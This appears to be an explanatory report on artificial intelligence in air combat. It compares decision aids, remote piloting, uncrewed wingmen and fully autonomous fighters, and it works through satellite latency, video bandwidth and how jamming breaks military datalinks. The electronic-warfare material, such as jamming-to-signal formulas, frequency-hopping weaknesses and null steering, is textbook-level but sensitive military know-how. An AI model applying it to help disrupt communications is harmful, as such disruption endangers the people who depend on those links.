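# AI and the pilot in air combat: decision aid, uncrewed wingman or replacement, and what jamming of datalinks changes

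## What does it mean for a pilot and a machine to fight as a team?

Air forces are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to combat aircraft. Some of this software advises the pilot in the cockpit, some controls uncrewed aircraft that a pilot commands from another aircraft, and some may eventually replace the pilot. A human who commands an aircraft from elsewhere depends on a datalink, a radio (sometimes optical) connection that carries commands, sensor data and status between aircraft, satellites and ground stations. An enemy can jam a datalink by transmitting radio energy at the receiver so that the receiver cannot recover the intended signal. Some people conclude from this that a human should stay on board, while others conclude that the machine should be able to carry on without one.

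Crewed-uncrewed teaming, called "manned-unmanned teaming" in older documents, means that crewed and uncrewed aircraft carry out one mission together, with a human directing the uncrewed ones. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research across defence, medicine and industry, defines human-autonomy teaming as interdependent work towards shared goals by people and autonomous agents with distinct roles. It rates such teaming high on both machine autonomy and human involvement, and an autonomous system by itself high on autonomy but low on involvement. On this account, the machine may do a great deal alone while the human stays fully occupied with other work. A description of any particular team therefore needs to list the tasks and who does each one.

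### The work in an air engagement

An engagement between aircraft breaks down into roughly six tasks:

- Detect: notice that something is there, by radar, by an infrared sensor or from another aircraft's report.
- Identify: establish what it is and which side it belongs to.
- Decide: choose whether to attack it, and with what.
- Manoeuvre: get to a position from which a weapon can reach the target, preferably one that the target's own weapons cannot reach.
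- Fire: release the weapon and, with many missiles, support it in flight.
- Assess: find out whether it hit, then shoot again, move on or leave.

Militaries call such a sequence a kill chain, and they divide it differently. US doctrine usually lists "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, lists only identifying, tracking and engaging. The exact divisions matter little, and in practice the tasks overlap anyway. A pilot starts manoeuvring long before the identification is complete, and may be working through the chain for several targets at once.

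How hard each task is depends on the distance. Within visual range, combat is mostly a contest of turning, fought with short-range infrared missiles and guns. Identification may take only a glance, so nearly all the difficulty lies in manoeuvring and firing, and seconds matter. Beyond visual range, the opponents may be tens of miles apart, and each sees the other only as a track on a display. Manoeuvre still matters, since a missile goes further when the launching aircraft is high and fast, and a target that turns away early may outrun it. But much of the difficulty is now in identifying and deciding. The pilot has to combine a radar return with the target's own radio and radar emissions, whether it returns a friendly code when electronically interrogated, and whatever other aircraft have seen. Much of this information arrives by datalink. The missile may then fly for about a minute, and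 the fighter that launched it often sends it corrections over a separate, small link until the missile's seeker can find the target.

An AI pilot that wins a close turning fight has shown that it can manoeuvre and shoot, but the win is almost no evidence that it can tell a bomber from an airliner at sixty miles.

### One intercept under four arrangements

Suppose a radar picks up a large unknown aircraft far out and heading for an air base. The aircraft will turn out to be an enemy bomber. The defenders could send any of four things to meet it.

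One option is a fighter whose pilot has a decision aid, which is software that informs, recommends or warns while the pilot decides and acts. Another is a remotely piloted aircraft. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, uses the term "remotely operated platform" and defines it as one whose active operator is not physically on it. A familiar example is the MQ-9A Reaper, which relies on a pilot who makes the decisions over a satellite link, as Joyce (2025) explains in *Beyond the buzzwords*.

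The third possibility is a crewed fighter accompanied by a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that fights under a human's direction. CCAs are also called "loyal wingmen", and the US Air Force programme that buys them is itself named Collaborative Combat Aircraft. American examples are Anduril's YFQ-44A, also known as Fury, and General Atomics' Gambit. Australia has the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, which is meant to fly with F-35A fighters or E-7A radar aircraft. A CCA can carry extra sensors or missiles ahead of the crewed aircraft it accompanies. It is also supposed to be cheap enough to lose, but Joyce is sceptical about how cheap CCAs are at present, because the engine used in all three designs costs on the order of a million US dollars, and the better sensors and missiles each cost hundreds of thousands or even millions. The pilot in the crewed fighter becomes something like a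 mission commander, who tells the CCA what to do and leaves the flying to it.

Finally, the defenders could send an uncrewed aircraft that fights alone. Commanders set its mission and limits before take-off, and software controls it from then on.

The table follows the intercept through all four. "Link" marks a task that requires a working datalink between the human and the aircraft.

| Task | Pilot with a decision aid | Remotely piloted aircraft | Uncrewed wingman under a pilot | Aircraft that fights alone |
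|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the bomber | Pilot; software sorts the tracks | Distant crew, from the aircraft's sensors (link) | Wingman's software | Software |
| Identify it | Pilot; software suggests a type | Distant crew (link) | Software suggests, pilot confirms (link) | Software |
| Decide to attack | Pilot; software may recommend | Distant crew (link) | Pilot (link) | Software, within limits that commanders set beforehand |
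| Manoeuvre | Pilot | Distant crew (link) | Wingman's software | Software |
| Fire | Pilot | Distant crew (link) | Wingman's software, once the pilot's order has arrived | Software |
| Assess the result | Pilot; software may help | Distant crew (link) | Software reports, pilot judges (link) | Software |

The wingman column shows one plausible split, and an air force could change individual cells, such as by letting the pilot approve a target earlier or requiring a fresh approval just before missile launch. The table also leaves out datalinks that help but aren't essential. A pilot alone in a fighter constantly uses datalinks to see what other aircraft see and loses a lot when they fail, but can still make every decision in the chain.

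A remotely piloted aircraft needs its datalink for everything. An uncrewed wingman needs it only for decisions that require human judgement, so it can keep flying and sensing when the link is interrupted. An aircraft with its pilot on board and a fully autonomous one need no link to a human controller, so jamming can be used to argue equally for keeping the pilot on board or for giving the machine more authority. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the link a "tether" and treats it as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. It proposes AI as the remedy, but the same weakness would also support keeping a pilot in the cockpit.

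### Automation, autonomy and the two jobs of the software

People often call both an autopilot and an AI pilot "autonomous", a habit that Joyce thinks does real damage. Joyce defines automation as carrying out actions by criteria that somebody fixed in advance, such as turning for home when fuel drops below a set level. Autonomy means planning and acting to reach a goal without direct human involvement. An aircraft has some autonomy if it is told to "keep that bomber away from the base" and works out its own route, timing and position. Joyce considers most aircraft flying today highly automated but not autonomous.

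Joyce also calls automation deterministic, but that test is less helpful than it sounds because a trained neural network can also give the same output for the same input every time. The more useful part of the distinction is whether an engineer specified the response to the situation beforehand. If nobody did, testers find it harder to establish what the aircraft will do.

A second distinction is between flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft stable and on its path without human steering, and mission autonomy, which chooses tactics and actions to carry out a task that a human has set. Bradley (2026) draws the same distinction in *Beyond the Airframe* but calls flight autonomy "platform autonomy". Bradley is a former F-16 pilot who now works for Shield AI, which makes the Hivemind mission software. The US Air Force buys mission autonomy for its CCAs separately from the airframes, and it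 has defined a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so that one company's software can run on another company's jet. In the table, flight autonomy covers only part of the "manoeuvre" row, while mission autonomy can extend to any of the rows, depending on how much people choose to delegate to it.

### Human in, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the human's role. A human is in the loop when the system needs that person's approval for each action. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself but the person can watch and stop it. A human is out of the loop when that person has no involvement once the system is running.

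The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are useful for describing a human's role in a single task, but misleading when applied to a whole aircraft. Joyce describes the Ghost Bat, its American counterparts and Turkey's Kızılelma as "human-on-the-loop" systems, and adds that they do not yet have the autonomy to make lethal decisions independently. But if an aircraft needs a human to make a lethal decision, the human is in the loop for that decision. Both of Joyce's statements can hold only if "on the loop" describes the pilot's role in flying the aircraft, not in firing its weapons.

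The phrases also depend on a working link. A pilot on the loop can stop a wingman only if the order to stop gets through. If jamming blocks the order and the wingman keeps its permission to fire, the pilot is out of the loop, even if the programme's documents say otherwise. If the wingman needs approval for each shot, the pilot keeps that authority under jamming, but the wingman cannot fire while the link is blocked.

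Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop terms like "human in the loop" for all weapons except nuclear ones. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive in 2023, and he points out that the directive does not contain that phrase. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before the weapon is launched. His easy case is a future air-to-air missile with an AI seeker. A commander authorises force, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can overrule it afterwards, much as with guided missiles now in service. His harder case is a second-generation CCA ordered to find and shoot enemy bombers. He argues that here too an accountable human has made the judgement, by sending that aircraft on that mission.

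The argument is sound as a reading of US policy, but the analogy weakens as the weapon operates for longer and over a larger area. A missile flies for a minute or so towards a target that a person has usually already chosen. A CCA on patrol might search a large volume of sky for an hour, during which an airliner could enter the area or a ceasefire could begin. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross has raised a similar concern about autonomous weapons generally, warning that the difficulty of predicting and limiting their effects makes it hard to comply with the laws of war.

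### Why a company and a ministry mean different things by "autonomous"

In March 2026 Bradley announced that Hivemind had flown on the YFQ-44A, met every test objective and shown "full mission autonomy". Three months earlier Joyce had called the same class of aircraft semi-autonomous and put fully autonomous combat aircraft in the 2040s. Bradley and Joyce are measuring different things, so their statements don't show that either is wrong or that the technology advanced sharply in between.

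Bradley is talking about how much tactical work the software does in flight, whereas US policy classifies weapon systems by who selects the target. The Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. This includes "operator-supervised" systems, which let the operator step in and halt an engagement. A semi-autonomous system may find, track and prioritise targets, and even time the shot, as long as an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group". So a CCA could plan its own approach, evade a threat and line up the shot, which Shield AI could fairly call full mission autonomy, and still be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because the pilot chose the bomber.

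The wording of an order can determine whether a wingman is a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon. Under the directive, a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a type of aircraft doesn't. "Attack those four" therefore keeps the wingman semi-autonomous, while "attack any bomber in this area" makes it autonomous, possibly with no change to the aircraft or its code. The boundary is not always clear. Just Security discusses whether drones sent against a formation of tanks may hunt for the individual tanks if the formation has scattered by the time they arrive twenty minutes later. The same question applies to a flight of four aircraft, which can scatter in much less than twenty minutes.

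Permission therefore matters as much as capability. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which the company markets as having an operator "on the loop". They can reportedly run a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. The article also warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Bradley's announcement calls for some caution because it is a vendor's account of its own test and does not list the objectives or state who, if anyone, approved targets.

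Even specialists with nothing to sell use "autonomous" inconsistently. CSIS says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, with Russia's V2U attack drone coming closest, but some pages later it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Governments have not settled on definitions either. States agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which adds that phrases such as "in the loop" are not universally agreed legal categories. In November, a UN weapons conference in Geneva agreed to two more years of work without negotiating binding rules, A News reported. The American definitions are also subject to change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and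 a review every year after that. The definitions used here come from the directive's 2023 text.

For air combat, it is safer to drop the adjective and return to the table to ask, for each task, who performs it, who may stop it, and whether that person needs a radio to stop it. Who should make which decisions when an enemy can cut the link between the human and the aircraft?

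## Why is remote control not enough for air combat?

A datalink limits a distant pilot even when nobody is jamming it. Pictures and commands take time to travel, and the link can carry only part of what the aircraft's sensors collect. Crews of the MQ-9 Reaper can tolerate both limits because they mostly watch and strike targets on the ground. A pilot in a turning fight can tolerate much less delay or missing data.

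### How a crew flies a Reaper

Remote piloting means flying an aircraft by continuous human commands sent over a datalink. A Reaper's pilot and sensor operator sit in a ground control station, essentially a cockpit on the ground. They send commands to the aircraft, and it sends back video. The aircraft also has to send a view from its nose so that the pilot can steer, and data such as wind speed, location and direction, according to *Drone, Inc*, an investigation by the campaign research group CorpWatch.

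For most of the Reaper's career, each flight has needed two crews. One at the airfield handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and handed the aircraft to a second crew in the United States, which flew the mission by satellite. The 919th Special Operations Wing's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet calls this arrangement "remote split operations". Munguia explains in *SLR* that crews use the direct link for manual take-offs and landings because the delay over the satellite link is too long.

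The US Air Force is now phasing that first crew out. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) describes the main way of operating as a US-based crew controlling the entire mission from beyond line of sight. The satellite delay remains, but the autopilot now takes off and lands while the distant crew supervises and can step in. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, every MQ-9 operator in training at the 49th Wing now certifies on this procedure in a simulator. So the Air Force has already given the aircraft one task that the delay made too hard for a remote pilot.

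### How far a direct link reaches

Direct radio is almost instantaneous, but the curve of the Earth eventually blocks it. The usual estimate of the distance to the radio horizon is

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. Pure geometry would give a factor of 3.57. The larger factor allows for the atmosphere, which normally bends radio waves slightly downwards. For an antenna at ground level and an aircraft at 10,000 m, the formula gives about 410 km.

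Real links often have a shorter range because hills block them, transmitter power is limited or the aircraft is flying lower. An Air Force operating concept for the older MQ-1 Predator, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the direct link's range as roughly 100 nautical miles (185 km). CorpWatch puts it at about 170 miles. If an aircraft drops to 100 m to hide from radar, the horizon limits its link with a ground-level antenna to about 41 km.

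Two aircraft at 10,000 m can in principle communicate directly by radio from over 800 km apart. This is one attraction of commanding an uncrewed wingman from a nearby fighter rather than from another continent, since the signal needs no satellite and arrives in under a thousandth of a second.

### What the delay costs

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at an altitude of 35,786 km. A picture relayed through the satellite from the aircraft to the pilot travels at least 71,572 km, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The pilot's command then makes the same journey in reverse. The aircraft therefore can't respond to an event in front of its camera for at least 0.48 seconds, even if the pilot reacts instantly and the equipment adds no delay.

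Two jets closing at 600 m/s come about 290 m nearer in the roughly half a second before a remote pilot's response takes effect. A jet in a level turn changes direction at a rate of g√(n² − 1)/v, where n is the load factor (the "9" in a 9 g turn), v is the speed and g is 9.81 m/s². At 9 g and 250 m/s this is about 20 degrees per second, so the opponent's nose swings about 10 degrees during that delay.

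The same calculation for other paths shows that the delay depends heavily on the satellite's height. All the figures are minimums, which assume that satellites are directly overhead and that processing takes no time.

| Path of the signal | Shortest round trip | Two jets closing at 600 m/s come nearer by | A jet in a 9 g turn swings by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio over 200 km | 0.001 s | 1 m | less than 0.1° |
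| One low-orbit satellite at 550 km | 0.007 s | 4 m | 0.1° |
| Low-orbit satellites relaying across 10,000 km | 0.07 s | 44 m | 1.5° |
| One medium-orbit satellite at 8,000 km | 0.11 s | 64 m | 2° |
| One geostationary satellite | 0.48 s | 290 m | 10° |

Working links are slower than this because the camera and radios add delay, and the signal usually crosses ground networks as well. The RAF ran its Reapers over telephone networks as well as satellite and direct radio, according to a British government answer published by Parallel Parliament. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) gives a typical one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds beyond line of sight, or 0.5 to 2.0 seconds for the full loop. That range is a general one from a 2005 Dutch report, so today's Reaper may have a shorter delay than the upper figure.

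Thirtyacre, a retired US Air Force colonel, also measured what such delays do to a dogfight. Twenty-nine current fighter pilots each flew 12 engagements against a computer opponent in a virtual-reality simulator. Half were fast fights that began head-on, with the jets 3.5 nautical miles apart at 450 knots. The others began side by side at 250 knots. He varied the total round-trip delay between zero and 1.25 seconds without telling the pilots which setting they had. He scored their position near the end of each fight from +1 (directly behind the opponent and pointing at it) to −1 (directly in front of it).

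A delay of 0.25 seconds did no measurable harm, and the pilots often failed to notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score fell by 0.41 in the fast fights and 0.47 in the slow ones. Thirtyacre argues that a drop that large between two evenly matched jets would put the delayed pilot deep on the defensive and probably mean a loss. In an earlier field test, delays of 1.5 seconds or more caused such severe control problems that pilots often hit the ground.

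The pilots usually knew what they wanted the aircraft to do, but they rolled past the intended angle or stopped short of it because they saw the aircraft's response too late. At delays of about 0.75 seconds or more, late throttle and speed-brake commands also caused large swings in speed, which left the jet turning too wide or without enough energy to finish a manoeuvre. Delay mattered less in fast fights because a pilot can hold one steady turn for a long time, and the delay has little effect until the turn has to change. In those fights, even a half-second delay made no statistically significant difference.

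The minimum geostationary delay of 0.48 seconds would not be enough to defeat a remote pilot in a fast, wide turning fight, but real control-loop delays range upward from about that figure. Delays in the upper half of Thirtyacre's range exceed 1.25 seconds, the limit beyond which he considers manual control unacceptable.

Some conditions in the experiment also favored the remote pilot. The simulated jet could reach 11 g, against its opponent's maximum of 7.3 g, which helped pilots recover from bad positions. Thirtyacre left out sensors and weapons, and virtual reality gave the pilots a far better view than a drone's camera does. However, one pilot averaged a score of 0.67 at the longest delay, so technique may matter a lot. Thirtyacre also suggests a display that predicts where the aircraft will be when a command arrives, and onboard software that manages its speed. Both would probably help,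 although the software would already take over part of the flying from the pilot.

### What fits through the link

According to Thirtyacre, every Western fighter pilot learns three rules, one of which is "Lose sight, lose fight." A pilot in a cockpit keeps sight of an opponent by turning their head, while a remote pilot sees only what a camera is pointing at, and only as much of it as the datalink can carry.

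Video needs more bandwidth than anything else a remote pilot's datalink carries. One uncompressed high-definition colour stream (1920 by 1080 pixels, 24 bits per pixel, 30 frames a second) takes about 1.5 billion bits per second, and six such cameras covering every direction would take 9 billion. The Predator's direct link had a capacity of 4.5 million bits per second. Engineers therefore compress the video heavily, lower the frame rate or narrow the view. *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes the resulting images as having low resolution, slow updates and a small field of view. It reports that graphical overlays, cameras that follow the operator's head and predictive displays can only partly make up for the loss.

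Satellite capacity is also shared among many aircraft. Baghal (2016), in *SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR*, describes a 2010 Air Force plan to increase drone patrols from 45 to 65 a day. The number of patrols would rise by less than half, but the Air Force expected the data rate to rise by 600 per cent, mostly because of better sensors. At the time of Baghal's paper, Predators and Reapers sent their surveillance video entirely over leased commercial satellites, which had no protection against jamming. Some of the video was unencrypted because encryption slowed the link, and hackers in Iraq and Afghanistan intercepted it with a $26 program. These figures are a decade old, and satellite capacity has grown a great deal since, but sensors have also improved.

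An order such as "attack track 14" fits into a few dozen bytes, while the video a pilot needs to fly the attack by hand takes millions of bits every second. ASDNews' *GA-ASI Demos BLOS Command and Control Over HF Using MQ-9* (2021) describes a demonstration that used this difference. General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI) controlled its MQ-9 Reaper over high-frequency radio. Such radio can reach beyond the horizon without a satellite, and the company claims a range of up to 8,000 miles, but it carries very little data. GA-ASI paired it with a US government autonomy package built for operations where communications are poor, which makes sense because a narrow link is far more useful when the aircraft can fly itself.

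### Do low orbits and better compression solve the problem?

Low-orbit satellites reduce the delay problem more than critics of remote piloting sometimes allow. A signal relayed by them across 10,000 km could make the round trip in about 0.07 seconds. That leaves 0.18 seconds for cameras, computers and ground networks before the total delay reaches the 0.25 seconds that did Thirtyacre's pilots no measurable harm, which is tight but not impossible. The speed of light alone is therefore a reason to reject remote dogfighting through geostationary satellites, but not through low-orbit ones.

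GA-ASI has flown a low-orbit satellite link on an MQ-9A. In its announcement, *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World*, the company promises lower operating costs and smaller hardware, but these are a manufacturer's claims and need independent confirmation.

Compression reduces the link capacity that video needs, and it can shorten the delay when full-size pictures would have to queue for a slow link. But efficient methods save data by comparing successive frames, and at 30 frames a second each frame the encoder holds back for comparison adds 0.033 seconds. Five such frames would use up nearly all of the remaining delay budget. In heavily compressed video, a lost packet can also spoil every frame that builds on it.

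The harder problem is keeping the link unbroken, because a remote pilot in a dogfight needs a current picture and a working command path at every moment. Hard turns make it difficult to keep an antenna pointed at a satellite. In a level 9 g turn, the aircraft banks at about 84 degrees, so an antenna on its back faces the horizon. Extra antennas and a large constellation would help, but low-orbit satellites cross the sky in minutes, so the terminal must keep switching between them. Unmanned Systems Technology (2022) describes a modem on the larger MQ-9B that switched between medium-orbit and geostationary satellites "within seconds". That is excellent for a surveillance aircraft, but an opponent in a dogfight can turn 40 degrees in two seconds.

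An enemy can also jam a low-orbit link or attack the operators at the other end. Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021) note in *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* that the civil war in Libya showed how vulnerable ground control stations are. Like CSIS, Caitlin Lee of the Mitchell Institute, a US air power think tank, sees the datalink as a weakness. But she points out in *For UAS to operate in contested airspace, autonomy is key*, published by Breaking Defense, that autonomous aircraft still need some communications to coordinate with each other and report what they did.

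When GA-ASI tested air combat in April 2023, it used AI pilots rather than having a human fly the aircraft by hand over its fast link. SatNews' *GA-ASI flies MQ-20 Avenger autonomously using LEO SATCOM datalink* (2023) reports that the AI pilots controlled the company's MQ-20 jet through live combat manoeuvres. The low-orbit link connected them with human pilots for coordinated manoeuvres, and engineers used it to retrain the AI pilots and send them back to the aircraft in flight. This is a company's account of its own demonstration, and it doesn't compare the AI pilots with a remote human pilot. But the division of work is sensible, because a remote pilot could lose the fight if the link paused halfway through a turn, while the same pause would only delay a software update.

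### Which decisions can wait?

Suppose an uncrewed fighter and a bomber are 100 km apart and closing at 600 m/s, so they will meet in about 167 seconds. A distant commander with a two-second loop loses a little over one per cent of that time when assigning the task, and about as much again when approving the target. The bomber moves 1.2 km closer during each exchange, but this hardly matters if the fighter's own sensors keep track of it. Approval can take longer if the commander needs to see a picture first. A compressed 100-kilobyte photograph takes eight seconds to send over a link that carries 100,000 bits per second, which is tolerable at this range.

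Manoeuvring at close quarters is different. Thirtyacre's fast fights began about 14 seconds before the jets passed each other, and from then on the right turn depended on what the opponent had just done. Missile defence leaves even less time, because the aircraft may have only a few seconds to turn and release decoys. A signal takes at least 0.48 seconds to travel from the aircraft to a remote pilot and back through a geostationary satellite, and a missile closing at 1,000 m/s covers 480 m in that time. Thirtyacre found that delay in the link adds to the time a human takes to decide. Onboard software or a pilot in the cockpit therefore has to handle these tasks.

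Calling off an attack falls between these cases. A commander can approve a target minutes early, while the link is good, but the reason to stop may appear only just before the aircraft fires, perhaps because the supposed bomber has started identifying itself as an airliner. A stop order delayed by a second will often still arrive in time, but if the link is down for a minute, the missile may hit before the order gets through.

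## How does jamming break a datalink, and what resists it?

A jammer can cut a datalink without damaging either end of it. In *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, Ghashghai (2004) distinguishes jamming, which acts on the receiver, from detection, in which an enemy finds an aircraft by listening for its transmitter.

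A two-way link has a receiver at each end, so a jammer may block one direction and leave the other working. Jamming the drone's receiver can stop the pilot's commands while video from the drone still arrives. Jamming the pilot's receiver can do the reverse. A satellite link adds a receiver on the satellite, which an enemy can jam from a position far from both the drone and the pilot.

### The jamming-to-signal ratio

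Whether jamming works depends mainly on the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S), the jammer's power at the receiver divided by the wanted signal's power there. Engineers usually express it in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 20 dB means a ratio of 100 and 40 dB means 10,000.

Radio signals spread out as they travel, and doubling the distance cuts the power that an antenna collects to a quarter. If the link transmits with power P_L from a distance R_L, the receiver collects

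S = k × P_L / R_L²

and from a jammer with power P_J at a distance R_J it collects

J = k × P_J / R_J²

"Power" here means the power radiated towards the receiver, including any focusing by the transmitting antenna. The constant k depends on the wavelength and the receiving antenna. If the antenna picks up both signals equally well, k is the same in both lines and cancels out:

J/S = (P_J / P_L) × (R_L / R_J)²

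The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, a set of teaching slides, derives the same relationship, though it turns the fraction upside down.

Military links also have protection that favours the wanted signal over the jamming. Processing gain comes from the way the radio codes its signal. Antenna discrimination is how much better the receiving antenna picks up the link than the jammer. Multiplying them gives the total protection, G, and the ratio that matters is then

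J/S after protection = (P_J / P_L) × (R_L / R_J)² / G

Suppose a jammer is 100 times as powerful as the link and 100 km from the drone. The link needs a margin of 10 dB, meaning that the wanted signal must end up ten times as strong as the jamming. J/S after protection therefore can't exceed 0.1. With 40 dB of protection (G = 10,000), the link holds as long as

100 × (R_L / 100)² / 10,000 ≤ 0.1

which gives a maximum link distance of about 316 km. With 20 dB of protection (G = 100), the maximum is about 32 km. The table adds two more levels of protection and a jammer that has come closer.

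| Protection | Link holds to, with the jammer at 100 km | Link holds to, with the jammer at 50 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 km | 1.6 km |
| 20 dB | 32 km | 16 km |
| 30 dB | 100 km | 50 km |
| 40 dB | 316 km | 158 km |

A signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so a nearby controller is far harder to cut off from a drone than a distant one. A signal from a fighter 10 km away is 900 times as strong as the same signal from a ground station 300 km away. To block the fighter's signal, a jammer would need 900 times the power needed to block the ground station's, or would have to be 30 times closer to the drone. JED's *jamming efficacy of communications links* (2022) describes how a signal can "burn through" jamming as two radios move closer together.

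The formula assumes a clear line of sight from both transmitters to the receiver. A hill or the curve of the Earth may shield a low-flying aircraft from a jammer on the ground, but it may also block the link. A jammed link may also slow down instead of failing completely. Ghashghai says the Common Data Link, a US family of links for sensor data, can drop from 274 to 10 million bits per second when jammed. The slower rate gains about 14 dB of margin because each bit lasts longer, so the receiver can collect more energy from it.

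### Spreading the signal over a wider band

An ordinary radio signal occupies one narrow band, so a jammer can put all its power there. As the U.S. Air Force Academy's *EP for Communications* explains, encryption hides the content of a message but leaves the signal just as easy to find and jam.

Spread spectrum helps resist jamming by using a much wider band than the data needs. In the direct-sequence version, the transmitter multiplies each bit by a fast, random-looking sequence of short pulses, or "chips". The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the same sequence, which returns the wanted signal to its original narrow band. The jamming does not match the sequence, so the same step spreads it across the wide band, and a filter removes most of it.

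The processing gain equals the number of chips per bit. With 1,000 chips per bit, the gain is 30 dB, so a jammer that arrives 20 dB stronger than the signal ends up 10 dB weaker. In a demonstration for students, the Academy uses a jammer 12 dB stronger than the signal, which makes a narrowband link useless. Spreading the same data with 64 chips per bit, a gain of about 18 dB, cuts the errors to nearly zero.

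Spreading the signal limits the data rate. At 1,000 chips per bit, a link that carries 1,000 bits per second takes up roughly 1 MHz of spectrum, which is easy to find. A compressed video stream of 10 million bits per second would need about 10 GHz, which is more than any air force will get. In a band of fixed width, the slower link has 40 dB more processing gain than the video link, so by the formula above it can work over 100 times the distance. A link that carries live video to a distant pilot is therefore much easier to jam than one that carries a commander's short orders, even if the radios are equally good.

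Frequency hopping spreads the signal by having the transmitter and receiver jump together from one frequency to another in a secret order. A jammer that stays on one frequency blocks only an occasional fragment, which error-correcting codes can usually rebuild. According to the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack*, a jammer can concentrate its power on a few channels and miss the rest, cover the whole band thinly, or sweep a strong signal across the band and hit each channel only part of the time. Covering 20 channels instead of one leaves a twentieth of the power in each, a loss of 13 dB.

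Link 16, the datalink that most NATO fighters share, uses frequency hopping. According to Rockwell Collins' *Frequently Asked Questions*, it operates between 969 and 1,206 MHz, excluding the frequencies that aircraft use to identify themselves. *NCW 101* (2010) explains that it hops among 51 frequencies about 77,000 times a second, so each hop lasts only 13 microseconds. Radio waves travel less than 4 km in that time, which means a jammer that has to hear each hop before responding will usually be too late. Link 16 also divides each second into 128 time slots so that many aircraft can take turns on one network.

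A jammer with enough power, or close enough, can overwhelm any radio link, so the claim in the training text *Transmission Protocols* that hopping makes Link 16 "nearly impossible to jam" is too strong as a general statement. Ghashghai more carefully says that no method makes a link immune and that designers can at best make jamming difficult and expensive.

Link 16's protection also limits how much data it can carry. Ghashghai puts its capacity at about 200,000 bits per second, enough for target positions and orders but not for the high-quality video a remote pilot would want. Several groups of radios can use the same band with different codes, but each group adds background noise for the others, and *NCW 101* notes that resistance to jamming falls as more groups share the band.

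Some newer jammers try to predict which frequency a radio will hop to next. Hughes (2026), in *Keeping the link*, argues that this has made traditional frequency hopping less useful. Hughes works for Doodle Labs, which sells radios with other defences, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. The claim is plausible for cheap radios that repeat a simple pattern, but much less convincing for Link 16, where, according to *Link-16 Data Exchange*, a secret key controls the transmitted waveform and a second key encrypts the data.

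### Aiming at the friend and away from the jammer

A directional antenna transmits and receives mostly along one beam. The beam's width in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. At 15 GHz the wavelength is 2 cm, so an antenna 20 cm across produces a beam about 7 degrees wide. At 1 GHz, close to Link 16's frequencies, a beam that narrow would require an antenna 3 m across, which is impractical on a fighter.

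Stealth fighters use the higher frequencies for this reason. The F-35's Multifunction Advanced Data Link works in the Ku band, at 12 to 18 GHz. Shephard Media's *MADL becomes a universal translator* explains that the link's narrow beams point directly at the receiving aircraft, which lowers the risk that an enemy will overhear the signal. The F-22 has a similar directional link, the Intra-Flight Data Link, which ADBR's *Advanced Data Links* describes as unique to that aircraft.

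In null steering, the receiver combines the signals from many small antenna elements so that the jammer's signal cancels out, leaving a blind spot, or "null", in the jammer's direction. Ghashghai estimates that typical airborne systems can remove another 20 to 60 dB of jamming this way, depending on the number of elements, the number of jammers and how the aircraft moves.

Such antennas are heavy. Ghashghai estimates that one with 250 elements weighs 45 pounds (20 kg) and one with 1,500 weighs about 130 pounds (59 kg), including the controller and power supply. A narrow beam also has to stay pointed at a moving aircraft, and it can't reach everyone in the area at once as an all-round broadcast can. Antennas also send and receive in other directions through weaker beams, called side lobes, and the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Protect* says that most jamming of radars enters through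 these. Datalink antennas have the same weakness.

If an uncrewed wingman flies between its commander and a jammer, its antenna can point back at the commander and away from the jammer. The commander's antenna has to point forwards, towards both the wingman and the jammer, so the jammer may block the wingman's reports more easily than the commander's orders.

### Relays, short bursts and lasers

A relay aircraft divides a long link into shorter ones. One relay at the midpoint halves the distance, which makes the signal at each receiver four times as strong. In the earlier example, the link with 20 dB of protection worked only up to 32 km. Two relays could carry an order 90 km in three steps of 30 km, if every receiver stayed at least 100 km from the jammer.

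Mobility Engineering Technology's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*, which presents GA-ASI's view, describes a column of aircraft many miles long. Jamming cuts the satellite links of the uncrewed aircraft at the front, while an aircraft at the back, outside the jammed area, keeps its link and relays data forward. This is sensible, but each relay is another aircraft to buy and another transmitter for the enemy to find. If the other aircraft depend on it, shooting it down cuts them off.

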